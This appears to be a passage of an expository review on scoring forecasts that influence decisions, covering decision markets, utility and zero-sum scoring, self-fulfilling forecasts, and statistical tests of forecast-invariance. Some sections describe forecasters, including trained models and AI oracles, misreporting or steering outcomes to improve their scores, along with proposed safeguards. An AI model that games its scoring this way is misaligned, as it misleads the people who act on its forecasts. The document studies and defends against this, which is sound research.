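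Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how a trader can profit by steering a decision. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher market probability of making a profit. The market probabilities are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes the probability for solar is 1/3. If the trader reports this, the company invests in wind, and the trader earns nothing because they left the wind estimate unchanged. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company invests in solar. The trader is then paid for correcting the solar estimate, which lowers the expected Brier loss by 1/9, but the company has a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5.

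The irreducible loss cancels in this example because the market subtracts one trader's score from another's. The trader therefore wants the company to take the action the market was most wrong about, whether or not that action's outcome is easy to predict.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can be strictly proper only if every action has some chance of occurring, whatever the traders forecast. Otherwise, two traders could disagree only about an action that will never happen. The same report would then be best for both, so at least one would have no reason to be truthful.

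The decision maker must also divide each score by the probability of the action taken. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect questions that are unlikely to be marked unless those questions are worth more when they are marked.

Suppose the job centre sends 90 percent of its clients, chosen at random, on the course with the higher forecast and 10 percent on the other. An honest forecaster has a weighted expected loss of

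0.9 × (0.25 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.1875 / 0.1) = 0.4375.

The probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the two per-action losses. The forecaster who reports 0.2 for computing has a loss of 0.34 on that course and a total loss of 0.5275. The false report now adds 0.09 to the loss, its full squared error, and sending more clients to the driving course does not improve the score. The weights work like those that carry a score over to a new action mix, where the target mix gives each action an equal share.

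The drawback is that the centre knowingly sends some clients on the worse course. If it sends a tenth of them, the share of all clients who find work falls from 50 to 47.5 percent. Sending only a hundredth helps the clients but makes the scores erratic. An honest forecaster's weighted loss is then about 0.25 for each of the 99 clients in 100 on the better course. For the one on the worse course, it is 6.25 if the client finds no work and 56.25 if the client does.

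Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. For example, a hospital is unlikely to withhold extra care from one patient in a hundred to keep its forecaster honest. Chen and colleagues point out that the decision maker doesn't have to fix the probabilities in advance, which makes the requirement slightly easier to meet. The forecasters only need to believe that every action will have some chance of being chosen and that the weights will match those chances.

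There is also an exception when people report at the same time. According to *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), someone who doesn't know what the others will report can't be sure which decision will follow. Under certain technical conditions, this uncertainty replaces the random choice, so a decision rule with no random element can still be strictly proper.

### Paying for results

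A decision maker who won't act at random can reward the forecaster for good outcomes instead of accuracy. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed this in 2020, and Boeken and colleagues call the resulting reward a utility score. The forecaster gives a conditional forecast, the decision maker takes the action that looks best under that forecast, and the forecaster's score is the value of the outcome to the decision maker.

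At the job centre, the utility score could be one point for every client who finds work. Honest forecasts earn 0.5 points per client on average, while steering clients towards the driving course earns 0.25. Theorem 3 proves that if forecast-invariance holds and the decision maker follows the forecast, no forecast has a higher expected utility score than the truth.

But many false forecasts score equally well. A forecaster who reports 0.9 and 0.1 also sends everyone on the computing course and earns the same 0.5 points. The utility score shows which course is better but not how good it is, so a record of such scores is little evidence of how accurate the probabilities are.

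Theorem 4 adds a small reward for accuracy. In loss terms, the payment becomes

utility − Δ × Brier loss,

where the Brier loss is for the action taken. Take Δ = 0.2. Honest forecasts then earn 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45. Reporting 0.9 for computing earns only 0.418, and steering clients to the driving course earns 0.2125. The forecaster therefore has to get the computing number right. The number for driving still goes untested, and can be anything that doesn't change the choice.

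The theorem requires Δ to be smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two actions, so the decision maker has to know a lower limit for that difference before asking for the forecast. For example, suppose the computing course costs more, and the extra cost is worth 0.24 points per client. Its expected utility is then 0.26, compared with 0.25 for the driving course. With Δ still at 0.2, an honest forecaster earns 0.21 and one who steers earns 0.2125, because the driving course's more predictable outcomes raise the score by more than the 0.01 difference in expected utility lowers it. Boeken and colleagues suggest that a known gap in expected utility is plausible when one option is a high-risk, high-reward action, such as a risky operation.

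Anyone who uses this remedy also has to quantify what they want. This is easy enough for a company that cares only about profit, but a hospital would have to weigh survival against pain and the cost of a bed. Hudson adds that the outcome might change the decision maker's values or ability to report them. The forecaster could then earn more by bringing about that change.

### Scoring only the error

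Since steering works through the irreducible loss, another remedy is to remove that part and score the divergence alone. This is harder than it sounds, because the divergence depends on the true probability, which nobody knows. Boeken and colleagues estimate it from a batch of cases with the same forecast. If the decision maker took a given action in n cases, and the outcome occurred in a share p̂ of them, the estimate for that action is

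(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The overall estimate is the average of the estimates for each action, weighted by how often each action occurred. If the forecast for one action is 0.2 and the event happens in 3 of the 10 cases where that action was taken, the estimate for that action is (0.3 − 0.2)² − (0.3 × 0.7)/9, or about −0.013.

The estimate of a squared error can be negative, even though the squared error itself can't. Even if the forecast of 0.2 is exactly right, 10 cases will often contain one or three events instead of two, so the squared gap between p̂ and f is above zero on average. The second term subtracts the amount expected from chance. A correct forecast then has an average estimate of zero, so some batches must give negative estimates to balance the positive ones. With a true probability of 0.2 and 10 cases, about half of all batches give a negative estimate. A negative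 estimate means only that the observed rate was closer to the forecast than expected from chance alone.

Without the correction, a forecaster could still gain a little by steering decisions towards predictable actions, because the expected value of the plain squared gap is (p − f)² + p(1 − p)/n, which includes 1/n of the irreducible loss.

Theorem 5 shows that if an observationally correct forecast exists, the divergence is lowest exactly when the forecast is observationally correct. This doesn't require forecast-invariance. The estimate works as an incentive at any batch size for which it can be calculated, even if it is noisy, because a forecaster who wants the best expected score cares only about the average. Under the job centre's clumsy rule, the forecasts of 0.4 and 0.4 have a divergence of 0.0225 and the truthful pair has a divergence of zero, so the truthful pair scores better.

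But if the centre picks the course with the higher forecast, the divergence is zero whether the forecaster is honest or reports 0.2 for computing. The forecaster no longer gains by lying but doesn't lose either, and the centre may still choose the wrong course. To penalise lying, the centre would again have to send some clients on the other course.

The method also needs at least two cases for every action that occurs, so it can't score one-off decisions. Removing the irreducible loss can also eliminate the reward for telling cases apart. If the scorer groups cases by the forecast they received, a forecaster who gives everyone the average rate has a divergence of zero, just like one who correctly identifies which clients will find work.

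### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes asking two or more forecasters for conditional forecasts and rewarding each one with the difference between their own score and the average score of the others. These rewards always sum to zero. If the decision maker takes an action with a more predictable outcome, everyone's score improves equally, so no forecaster gains an advantage over the others.

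The decision maker also needs a suitable way to combine the forecasts. In Hudson's main version, the decision maker takes the action with the most favourable forecast from any forecaster. Suppose both of the job centre's forecasters report 0.2 for computing, so that the centre chooses the driving course and both get zero. If one of them reported the true 0.5 instead, the centre would choose computing and the honest forecaster would be ahead by 0.09. If both exaggerate the driving course's prospects, either can win by telling the truth about it, because the other's exaggeration still leads the centre to choose it.

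Hudson proves that in any equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing only their own report, the decision maker takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are true. The decision maker does not need to choose at random or state their utility. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this result.

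The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Without that assumption, the problem with the solar and wind market can return. Suppose the true rate for the driving course is 0.45, and one forecaster knows this while the other believes it is 0.15. Both know that the rate for computing is 0.5. If the better-informed forecaster is honest, the centre chooses computing and both get zero. If that forecaster reports 0.51 for driving, the centre chooses driving. The better-informed forecaster's divergence is then 0.0036 and the rival's is 0.09, a lead of about 0.086. The better-informed forecaster gains by lying because the centre then chooses the course whose rate the rival has wrong.

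Hudson tested the idea by training small models in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training let the models benefit from their effect on the decision. Models trained in the ordinary way became more accurate about the action taken. Their accuracy across all actions improved at first but then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped rising. With zero-sum training, accuracy and utility both continued to improve. In one version, randomly switching off parts of the model during training made the two competing predictions differ, and this did not lead to dishonesty. The differences were small, though, and Hudson calls for tests in more complex environments and for theory that covers forecasters with different information.

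Relative scores are also hard to transfer to other settings. In equilibrium every forecaster scores zero, whether the outcomes were easy or hard to predict, so the score can't be used to estimate how large a forecaster's errors would be elsewhere.

### Steering with a single number

A forecaster who publishes a marginal forecast has no second, untested forecast to misreport, but can still choose the published number for its effect on the outcome. Suppose that forecasting a sold-out concert makes people buy tickets sooner, so that publishing f makes the actual probability of selling out 0.36 + 0.4f. The only correct forecast is 0.6, with an expected Brier loss of 0.24. Publishing 0.8 raises the actual probability to 0.68. That forecast is wrong by 0.12, but its expected loss is only 0.232 because the outcome has become less uncertain.

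For every strictly proper scoring rule, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case where outcomes react to forecasts in such a way that exactly one forecast is correct, yet some incorrect forecast scores better. They also prove that if the reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never correct, at least among forecasts that don't assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any outcome.

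The size of the error depends on the strength of the reaction. If the actual probability rises by α for each unit of increase in f, setting the slope of the expected Brier loss to zero gives

error of the best-scoring forecast = α × (f − 0.5).

With α = 0.4 and f = 0.8, the error is 0.12, as in the concert example. The formula applies when α is below 0.5 and the point of zero slope lies between 0 and 1. Otherwise, the best-scoring forecast is 0 or 1. For example, if the actual probability is 0.24 + 0.6f, the correct forecast is still 0.6, with a loss of 0.24. But a promoter who announces that the concert is certain to sell out has a loss of 0.16, because the concert then sells out 84 percent of the time.

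A different scoring rule can shrink these errors when there are only two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the error as close to zero as desired for any given limit on the strength of the reaction. However, the reward for accuracy under these rules varies enormously with the probability. In their illustration, a forecaster might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random linear reactions with five possible outcomes, and the best-scoring forecasts were an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

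Even a forecaster who reports only correct forecasts may have several to choose from, each of which would come true if reported, as in the bank-run example. The score may give the forecaster no reason to choose the one that leads to the better outcome.

Some procedures avoid the incentive to steer outcomes by treating the outcome probabilities as fixed while they improve the forecast. One is retraining on past data, which produces a correct forecast when it converges. Oesterheld and colleagues find that prediction markets also come close to correct forecasts if each trader has little influence on the market's forecast. Such a trader gains little by trying to change the outcome.

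### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

The incentive to steer disappears if the forecast can't affect the outcome. Stuart Armstrong developed this idea for AI oracles, systems that answer questions but don't pursue goals of their own. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke describe an oracle that gets a score only when nobody reads its answer. The oracle first commits to a forecast, and a random event then decides whether people see it. If they don't, the operators wait for the outcome and score the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the general approach as having the oracle predict worlds it cannot influence.

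To score well, an oracle then has to predict what happens when its answer stays hidden. Suppose the river office installs such an oracle and hides its forecast on one stormy evening in twenty. If the crew never puts up the barrier without a forecast, the best answer on those evenings is 0.8, with an expected loss of 0.16. On the other nineteen evenings, the crew reads the forecast and puts up the barrier, so the same 0.8 would have an expected loss of 0.49.

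The oracle has been honest throughout, and its answer is useful because the crew want to know what will happen if they do nothing. But the score of 0.16 applies to a deployment in which nobody reads the forecast. Using it to judge forecasts that people do read means transferring it to a different deployment, so the requirements for such a transfer apply.

A conditional forecast makes this possible in principle. The office would need the crew to raise the barrier on some of the unread evenings, preferably chosen at random, so that the records contained a loss for each action. It could then apply the transfer formula with the crew's actual action mix. If the crew never raises the barrier on those evenings, the oracle's number for "barrier up" is never tested, and the oracle has no incentive to get it right.

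The transfer also depends on forecast-invariance, which the office can't test on evenings when nobody reads the forecast. If residents clear their drains after reading a high forecast, the oracle's answers will still describe a street with blocked drains, because it is scored only on unread forecasts. After 100 storms, the office would have about five scored forecasts, and to get them it would have kept a warning from the town on five evenings.

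### What a good record is worth

Suppose the job centre's steering forecaster has now dealt with 1,000 clients. The forecast was 0.25, a quarter of the clients found work, and the average loss was close to 0.1875. The centre can conclude that the forecast for the driving course is right, but it has no evidence about the forecast for the computing course. The steering forecaster's loss is lower than the 0.25 average loss of an honest forecaster at another centre because of the choice of course, not because of greater skill.

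If a third centre divides its clients equally between the courses, the honest forecaster will have an expected loss of about 0.219 and the steering forecaster about 0.264. Nobody could predict this reversal from the old records alone, because they include no clients who took the computing course.

Even an honest forecaster can earn a good score by steering decisions. Hudson lists selection as one way a predictive model could come to influence outcomes without anyone intending it, and the same could happen with people. Suppose several forecasters make honest mistakes about the computing course. Those who underestimate it enough will lead their clients to take the driving course, and will have lower losses as a result. An employer who keeps the forecasters with the best scores will therefore keep the ones who made that mistake.

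Breaking down the losses by action, and reporting how often each action was taken, would show that the steering forecaster was scored on only one course. To test its forecasts for the other course, the centre needs cases in which something other than those forecasts decided the action, such as a lottery or a period when the forecasts stayed private. A few would be enough. If a lottery sent 50 clients on the computing course, about 25 would find work, compared with the 10 the forecaster had predicted.

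## How can forecast-invariance be tested?

Each stormy evening has one published forecast and one outcome, so nobody can see what would have happened after a different forecast. Testing forecast-invariance means comparing groups of evenings, and which groups to compare depends on the hypothesis. Three hypotheses are easy to confuse:

- No effect: the outcome is equally likely whatever forecast people see.
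- No direct effect: the forecast affects the outcome only through the recorded action.
- Equal rates: in two particular deployments, the outcome is equally likely after each action.

Forecast-invariance means that rates are equal in any two deployments that differ only in the published forecast. Boeken and colleagues point out that it holds if there is no direct effect and the action and outcome have no hidden common cause.

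In the ordinary flood case, the forecast changes the number of floods only by affecting whether the barrier is up. It doesn't change the flood rate with the barrier up or the rate with it down.

Now suppose residents trust the barrier and stop clearing their drains when they read a high forecast. The barrier goes up on 20 percent of evenings after a low forecast and 50 percent after a high one. With the barrier up, the street floods on 25 percent of evenings after a low forecast and 58 percent after a high one. With the barrier down, it floods on 80 percent of evenings after either forecast. Overall, the street floods on 69 percent of evenings whichever forecast the office publishes. The high forecast more than doubles the chance of a flood when the barrier is up, but comparing only the overall flood rates would miss this effect.

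At the hospital where a lottery replaced the nurses' judgement, both readmission rates changed even though the forecast affected patients only through the visits. Rates can also be equal when the forecast affects patients in other ways. Suppose two stroke clinics give all their patients the same discouraging forecast of 0.6. In both clinics, 45 percent of the patients who have physiotherapy still can't walk unaided after six months. The rates are equal because both clinics discourage their patients equally. If either clinic kept its forecasts private, its rate would be 30 percent.

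| Case | No effect | No direct effect | Equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier works, drains unaffected | false | true | true |
| Residents neglect their drains | true | false | false |
| Lottery replaces the nurses | false | true | false |
| Two clinics publish the same forecast | false | false | true |

Each hypothesis is true in at least one case where the other two are false, so confirming one of them doesn't settle the others.

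### Testing for any effect at all

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss, to separate the effect of forecasts on outcomes from the information forecasts carry about them. They then compare the outcome rates of the two groups with a standard test, such as the chi-squared test. An organisation can do this while it is still collecting data, before it has a model to deploy.

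They also give a formula for the number of cases needed in each group. If the outcome rates after the two predictions are r₀ and r₁, it is

N = 3.841 × [2(r₀ + r₁) − (r₀ + r₁)²] / [2(r₀ − r₁)²],

where 3.841 is the value that the chi-squared statistic must exceed to be significant at the 5 percent level. For rates of 0.3 and 0.2, N is 144.

Gower-Winter and Krempl describe N as the estimated minimum for detecting an effect. But they derive it by setting the chi-squared statistic for average data equal to the critical value, and in actual samples the statistic falls short of that value about half the time. A test with 144 cases per group therefore has only about a 50 percent chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance, called the test's power, to the usual 80 percent requires about 290 cases per group. Small effects need far more data. For rates of 0.26 and 0.24, the formula gives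 about 3,600 cases per group, while 80 percent power requires about 7,400.

A real-world example comes from a fashion website that placed recommended items at random positions on the page. The position, left or right, serves as the prediction, and a click is the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's data was so small that tests on random samples of 10,000 detected it only 9 percent of the time, and tests on samples of 100,000 detected it 52 percent of the time.

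This example tests the statistical method but provides little evidence about forecasts, because a shirt's position on a web page isn't a forecast. Gower-Winter and Krempl also use the women's data to measure their method's false-alarm rate, which assumes that position has no effect on women, and a p-value of 0.87 can't establish that.

They acknowledge that their test can show that predictions affect outcomes but not that they don't, because effects may cancel if predictions help some people and harm others. Even a clear positive result is ambiguous for forecast-invariance. A town that publishes flood warnings hopes they will change the number of floods.

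*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, which tests for changes in which cases appear. It divides the range of a feature into bands, gives neighbouring bands opposite predictions and periodically swaps them. If cases become more common in a band while it has one of the predictions, that prediction may be attracting them. In simulations where predictions had no effect, the method gave false alarms in up to 20 percent of runs, although the significance level was set at 1 percent. The method doesn't examine outcomes after an action, so it can't test forecast-invariance.

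### Comparing outcomes within each action

An analyst can test forecast-invariance by assigning forecasts at random, leaving people free to act as they normally would, and comparing outcome rates across forecasts separately for each action. The result applies only to the forecasts and audience tested. On the street with the neglected drains, this test would show that the flood rate with the barrier up is 25 percent after a low forecast and 58 percent after a high one.

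A difference within an action can arise either because the forecast affects the outcome directly, as it does through the drains, or because it changes which cases receive the action, as it did when the hospital's director brought in the lottery.

The cause determines what to record next. The hospital should record each patient's risk group, and the river office should find out what residents are doing about their drains.

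### Randomising the forecast and the action

The most direct way to separate the two causes is a factorial design, which randomizes both the forecast and the action. At a stroke clinic, one coin toss could decide whether a patient hears the forecast of 0.6 and another whether the patient gets physiotherapy. The true rates of being unable to walk unaided might be as follows.

| | Hears no forecast | Hears 0.6 |
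|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapy | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| No physiotherapy | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Physiotherapy is assigned at random, so the gap between 0.30 and 0.45 must be a direct effect of the forecast. The clinic would need about 160 patients in each of the two physiotherapy groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect. Pooling patients with and without physiotherapy would be a mistake here, because the forecast makes no difference to those without physiotherapy, which halves the average effect.

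The design counts any effect of the forecast that does not act through the recorded action as a direct effect. If therapists work less hard with patients who have a poor forecast, the rates will differ even if the patients' motivation is unchanged. Counting this as a direct effect is appropriate, because a log that records only "physiotherapy" doesn't show whether the course was good or half-hearted.

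However, forecast-invariance can pass a factorial trial and still fail in practice. Suppose several hospitals assigned home visits at random, and only some of their directors saw the readmission forecast. With the same kinds of patient as before, the readmission rates in every hospital would be 0.25 with a visit and 0.50 without, so the trial would correctly find no direct effect of the forecast. But if nurses went back to choosing patients wherever the director had not seen the forecast, the rates there would be 0.40 with a visit and 0.20 without. Assigning actions at random removes the influence of hidden common causes, so the trial can't detect the effect those causes have when people choose the actions.

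A clinic may also be unwilling to withhold physiotherapy at random. Kwon and Roth (2024), in *Testing Mechanisms*, note that researchers often haven't randomised the intermediate step, because they lacked the foresight or budget, or because it wasn't feasible. Researchers in that position have to look for direct effects with only the forecast randomised.

### The instrumental inequality

Selection can explain differences within an action only up to a limit, which Pearl derives in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (2013, originally 1995).

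Suppose a clinic shows each patient either a high or a low forecast of a bad outcome, chosen at random, and lets doctors decide on physiotherapy as usual. Of the patients who see the high forecast, 70 percent have both physiotherapy and a bad outcome. Of those who see the low forecast, 50 percent have both physiotherapy and a good outcome.

If the forecast has no direct effect, each patient's outcome with physiotherapy is the same whichever forecast they see. At least 70 percent of the first group would therefore do badly with physiotherapy, and at least 50 percent of the second group would do well with it. The clinic formed the groups at random, so apart from chance variation they contain the same kinds of patient. The shares of such patients who do badly and who do well with physiotherapy would then add up to at least 120 percent, which is impossible. So for some patients, the forecast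 must have changed the outcome by a route other than the decision to give physiotherapy.

In general, for each action a, the absence of a direct effect implies

P(A = a, Y = 1 | high) + P(A = a, Y = 0 | low) ≤ 1,

and the same with "high" and "low" exchanged. With two possible actions, this gives four inequalities to check. Pearl points out that they are related to Bell's inequality in quantum physics, which also limits the correlations that hidden common causes can produce.

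*On falsification of the binary instrumental variable model* (Wang, Robins and Richardson, 2016) shows how to test each inequality as an ordinary comparison of two proportions. A violation also gives a lower limit for the average direct effect. In the clinic, this limit is 0.7 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.2. If every patient had physiotherapy, showing the high forecast instead of the low one would raise the rate of bad outcomes by at least 20 percentage points. With 50 patients in each group, an excess of 0.2 is about two standard errors.

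Passing the test is much less informative than failing it. Suppose 80 percent of patients have physiotherapy after either forecast, and the rate of bad outcomes among them is 45 percent after the high forecast and 30 percent after the low one, which leaves 70 percent with good outcomes after the low forecast. The sum is then 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.92, which satisfies the inequality even though the forecast has a direct effect of 15 percentage points.

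If doctors give physiotherapy to a share s of patients after either forecast, choosing them without regard to how they are likely to do, the sum is s(1 + d), where d is the direct effect. The test can then detect the direct effect only if d exceeds 1/s − 1. That threshold is 0.11 when 90 percent of patients have physiotherapy and 0.25 when 80 percent do. When half do, the threshold is 1, and no direct effect can violate the inequality because d cannot exceed 1.

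A violation is also impossible if the crew raises the barrier on 90 percent of evenings after a high forecast and 10 percent after a low one, because for each action, the shares after high and low forecasts add up to only 100 percent. The test is therefore least useful where forecasts change actions the most.

*Testing Partially-Identifiable Causal Queries Using Ternary Tests* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2026) explains that causal models with different answers to a question can produce exactly the same data. Collecting more data doesn't help distinguish such models. The paper proposes tests with a third possible result, "unidentifiable", for data that both kinds of model could have produced. Treating a pass on the instrumental inequality as evidence of no direct effect ignores the possibility that a model with a direct effect could have produced the same data.

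The inequality also appears to be useless as a test when the action is continuous. Pearl conjectured that any data could then arise without a direct effect, and reports that Huy Cao proved this for cases where the randomised variable is discrete, as a forecast in whole percentages is. A lender can't solve this by sorting its interest rates into bands, because if the forecast changes the rate within a band, the effect of that unrecorded change may show up in the test as a direct effect.

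### Assuming that nobody does the opposite

The test becomes much more sensitive if we also assume that a high forecast may lead a doctor to prescribe physiotherapy but never to withhold it. Since 80 percent of patients have physiotherapy after either forecast, the forecast can't have changed anyone's treatment. But 24 percent of patients have both physiotherapy and a bad outcome after the low forecast, compared with 36 percent after the high one, so the forecast must have changed some outcomes directly.

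Kwon and Roth generalise this argument. Without a direct effect, the forecast can't raise the share of cases with a particular action and outcome by more than the share of cases that switch to that action. Their version allows actions with several values, several recorded actions at once, and a limited number of people who do the opposite of what the assumption requires.

Kwon and Roth apply it to an experiment in Saudi Arabia, where most men underestimated how many other men accepted women working outside the home. Researchers told a random group of men the truth, then offered every man in the experiment a choice between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-search service. The information led more men to choose the service and more wives to apply for jobs over the next five months. Kwon and Roth reject the hypothesis that the sign-ups explain the whole effect on applications. Among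 couples who wouldn't have signed up either way, they estimate that the information led at least 11 percent of the women to apply.

The experiment resembles a published forecast whose readers take some actions that the log doesn't record. If the log included only the sign-ups, the same action would appear to have different results depending on what people had read.

In their other example, therapy for new mothers improved the women's economic position years later. Kwon and Roth reject the hypothesis that a grandmother's presence in the home explains the whole effect. They also reject the hypothesis that a better relationship with the husband does, but they can't reject the hypothesis that the two together explain it. An analyst could use the same approach to test whether a more detailed log is enough, for example by testing "barrier up" alone and then with the starting time. As Kwon and Roth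 caution, failing to reject an explanation doesn't prove that it is complete.

### Comparing two deployments

Many organisations can't assign forecasts at random but have records from before and after publication, or from two towns. For each action, they can test whether the outcome rates are the same in both sets of records. Economists similarly use tests of super-exogeneity to check whether a relation still holds after a policy change.

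A difference between deployments has more possible causes than a difference between random groups. The second town may have worse drains, or the second winter may have heavier storms. A partial remedy is to compare how the flood rate after each action changed in the town that began publishing its forecasts with how it changed over the same winters in a town that kept its forecasts private. This works if, without publication, those rates would have changed by the same amount in both towns.

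The choice of variables to hold fixed also matters. In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed invariant causal prediction, a method for finding causes that uses data from several environments. For every set of recorded variables, it tests whether the distribution of the outcome given those variables is the same in all environments. It then reports the variables that belong to every set that passes. If the environments don't alter how the outcome itself comes about, and the tests have a 5 percent error rate, the reported variables are all direct causes with at least 95 percent probability.

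Peters and his colleagues assume that the outcome's mechanism is stable and use that assumption to find the causes. An analyst testing for stability has to choose the variables first, on causal grounds, and then check whether the rates agree. Trying every set of variables until one passes would be risky, because a set can pass when there are too few data to detect a difference.

At the hospital, the action alone fails the test, but the action and the risk group together pass. However, the nurses visited all the high-risk patients and no one else, so the test provides no evidence about unvisited high-risk patients or visited low-risk patients, two combinations that occur only under the lottery.

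Continuous features cause a deeper problem because no test of conditional independence works in general for continuous variables, as Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2020. If a test raises false alarms at most 5 percent of the time for every distribution where two variables are independent given a third, it also detects any particular dependence at most 5 percent of the time, which is no better than raising the alarm at random.

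If the analyst holds fixed only a few categories, such as two actions and two risk groups, they can count outcomes within each. Rainfall is harder to hold fixed because no two evenings have exactly the same amount. The analyst has to compare evenings with similar rainfall and assume that the flood risk hardly changes between them. Shah and Peters suggest predicting each of the two variables being tested from the one held fixed, then testing whether the prediction errors are correlated. This works only if the predictions are accurate enough.

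Dividing the data into many small groups doesn't remove the difficulty. Wang and colleagues used records of 3,010 men to test whether living near a college affects men's earnings only through education. When the men were grouped by work experience, which made 24 groups, the test rejected the hypothesis. Adding race and region made 819 groups, and the test no longer rejected it. The extra features may have removed a source of bias, but with fewer than four men in the average group, the test also had little chance of rejecting the hypothesis even if it was false. Wang and colleagues caution that the result supports the hypothesis only for someone who believes the sample is large enough and has independent reasons to accept the assumptions.

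### Showing that a rate has stayed the same

Suppose that 5 of 50 tenants in the first city fell behind with the rent after an adviser's visit, and that 6 of 50 did in the second city, where the forecasts are public. The difference is far from significant, but a 90 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 12, so the data are consistent with either a stable rate or a doubled one.

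In an equivalence test, the analyst first decides how large a change would matter, then assumes the change is at least that large unless the data reject that hypothesis. The usual procedure tests separately for a rise and a fall of that size, each at the 5 percent level, which is equivalent to checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval is within the chosen limits. Drug regulators use the same approach to decide whether a generic medicine is close enough to the original.

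The analyst can set the limit according to the purpose of the comparison. In the second city, Forecaster 2 stays ahead of Forecaster 1 as long as the rate after a visit is below 0.175. If the rate was 0.10 in the first city, a rise of less than 0.075 leaves the ranking unchanged. A fall would increase Forecaster 2's lead, so the analyst only needs to rule out a rise of 0.075 or more.

With four times as many tenants in each city and the same rates, 20 of 200 and 24 of 200, the interval runs from −0.031 to 0.071. The upper end is below 0.075, so the data now support the claim that the rate is stable enough for the ranking to hold. The ordinary test is not significant for either sample size, so it would not have distinguished between them. If the true rate is 0.10 in both cities, the equivalence test has an 80 percent chance of passing with about 200 visited tenants in each.

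Bhadane and colleagues mention a similar test with three possible results, depending on whether the confidence region is entirely inside the hypothesis, entirely outside it, or partly inside and partly outside. For the 50 tenants in each city, the result would be undecided. More data can resolve this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty that remains when the data satisfy the instrumental inequality.

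The test should compare outcome rates rather than Brier losses. A forecast of 0.5 has the same Brier loss whether or not the outcome occurs, so its loss under each action would stay the same even if every visit stopped working.

### When decision makers adapt

The sample sizes above treat cases as independent, but one judge may decide hundreds of cases and learn from each. In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw a risk score for defendants with even case numbers and no score for the rest. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) argues that such a trial may not show what the judge would do with a score in every case.

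Three models describe how often a judge follows the score when it conflicts with the judge's own view. In the first, judges follow the score more often as they see it in a larger share of cases. In the second, judges have a limited capacity to respond to warnings and follow the score less often as they see more high-risk scores. In the third, judges lose trust in the score as they see more errors.

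Suppose that following the score every time would raise the detention rate by 20 percentage points. The percentage of conflicts in which a judge follows the score is 50 plus 0.4 times the percentage of cases that come with a score. If every case has a score, the judge follows it in 90 percent of conflicts, and the detention rate rises by 18 points. In a trial where half the cases have a score, the judge follows it in 70 percent of conflicts, and the measured rise is 14 points.

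With limited capacity, the trial instead overstates the effect of full use. Suppose half of all scores are high, and the share of conflicts in which the judge follows the score falls by 0.4 times the share of all cases with a high score. Full use then raises detention by 6 points, while the trial estimate is 8 points.

A standard check for influence between cases can miss this. The researchers in Dane County reordered the cases and found no significant sign that earlier cases had affected later ones. Raji and Liu point out that reordering doesn't change the share of cases with a score. After enough cases, the share a judge has seen settles near one half in any order, and the judge's reliance on the score settles with it. They propose randomising judges as well as cases, so that some judges see a score every time and others never do.

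Raji and Liu also used the Dane County data to simulate several judges. Changing how the trial distributed the scores altered the estimated effect on decisions by a factor of up to ten for one group of defendants and hardly at all for another. The simulated judges follow the researchers' models, so the simulation shows how much the trial's design could matter but doesn't show how real judges behave.

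In these models, adaptation affects only the judge's decisions, and a defendant's outcome after a given decision stays the same. But when judges know more than the records contain, adaptation changes both the mix of decisions and the outcome rates among defendants who receive the same decision, so the trial can give wrong estimates of both.

At the hospital, suppose nurses see a score that is no better than a lottery at identifying high-risk patients. At first they follow it for a fifth of patients and use their own judgement for the rest. The readmission rate among visited patients is then 0.37, close to the 0.40 without a score. After a year of seeing the score for every patient, they follow it for four fifths of them, and the rate falls to 0.28. A short trial might well find no significant departure from forecast-invariance and miss the much larger departure that develops later.

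*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials in which people made repeated decisions with the help of an algorithm. Only 51 assessed whether the algorithm's effect changed with repeated use or persisted after the help ended. In 52 trials, researchers randomised individual decisions, the design that Raji and Liu criticise.

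Wang and Baiocchi calculate how large that design's error can be. Suppose the algorithm is right 80 percent of the time, and long use makes people 20 percentage points more likely to follow it, whether or not it is right. A long trial that provides the algorithm's help with a random half of decisions then underestimates the gain in correct decisions by 6 percentage points. If false alarms gradually lead people to ignore the algorithm, the trial overestimates the gain.

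One proposed design gives each decision maker a schedule for using the algorithm. Some always have it, some never do, and others start or stop using it at staggered dates. Comparing new users with people who have never used it gives the immediate effect, and comparing experienced users with new ones shows how the effect changes with practice. The decisions of people who have just stopped using it show whether it has improved or weakened their own judgement.

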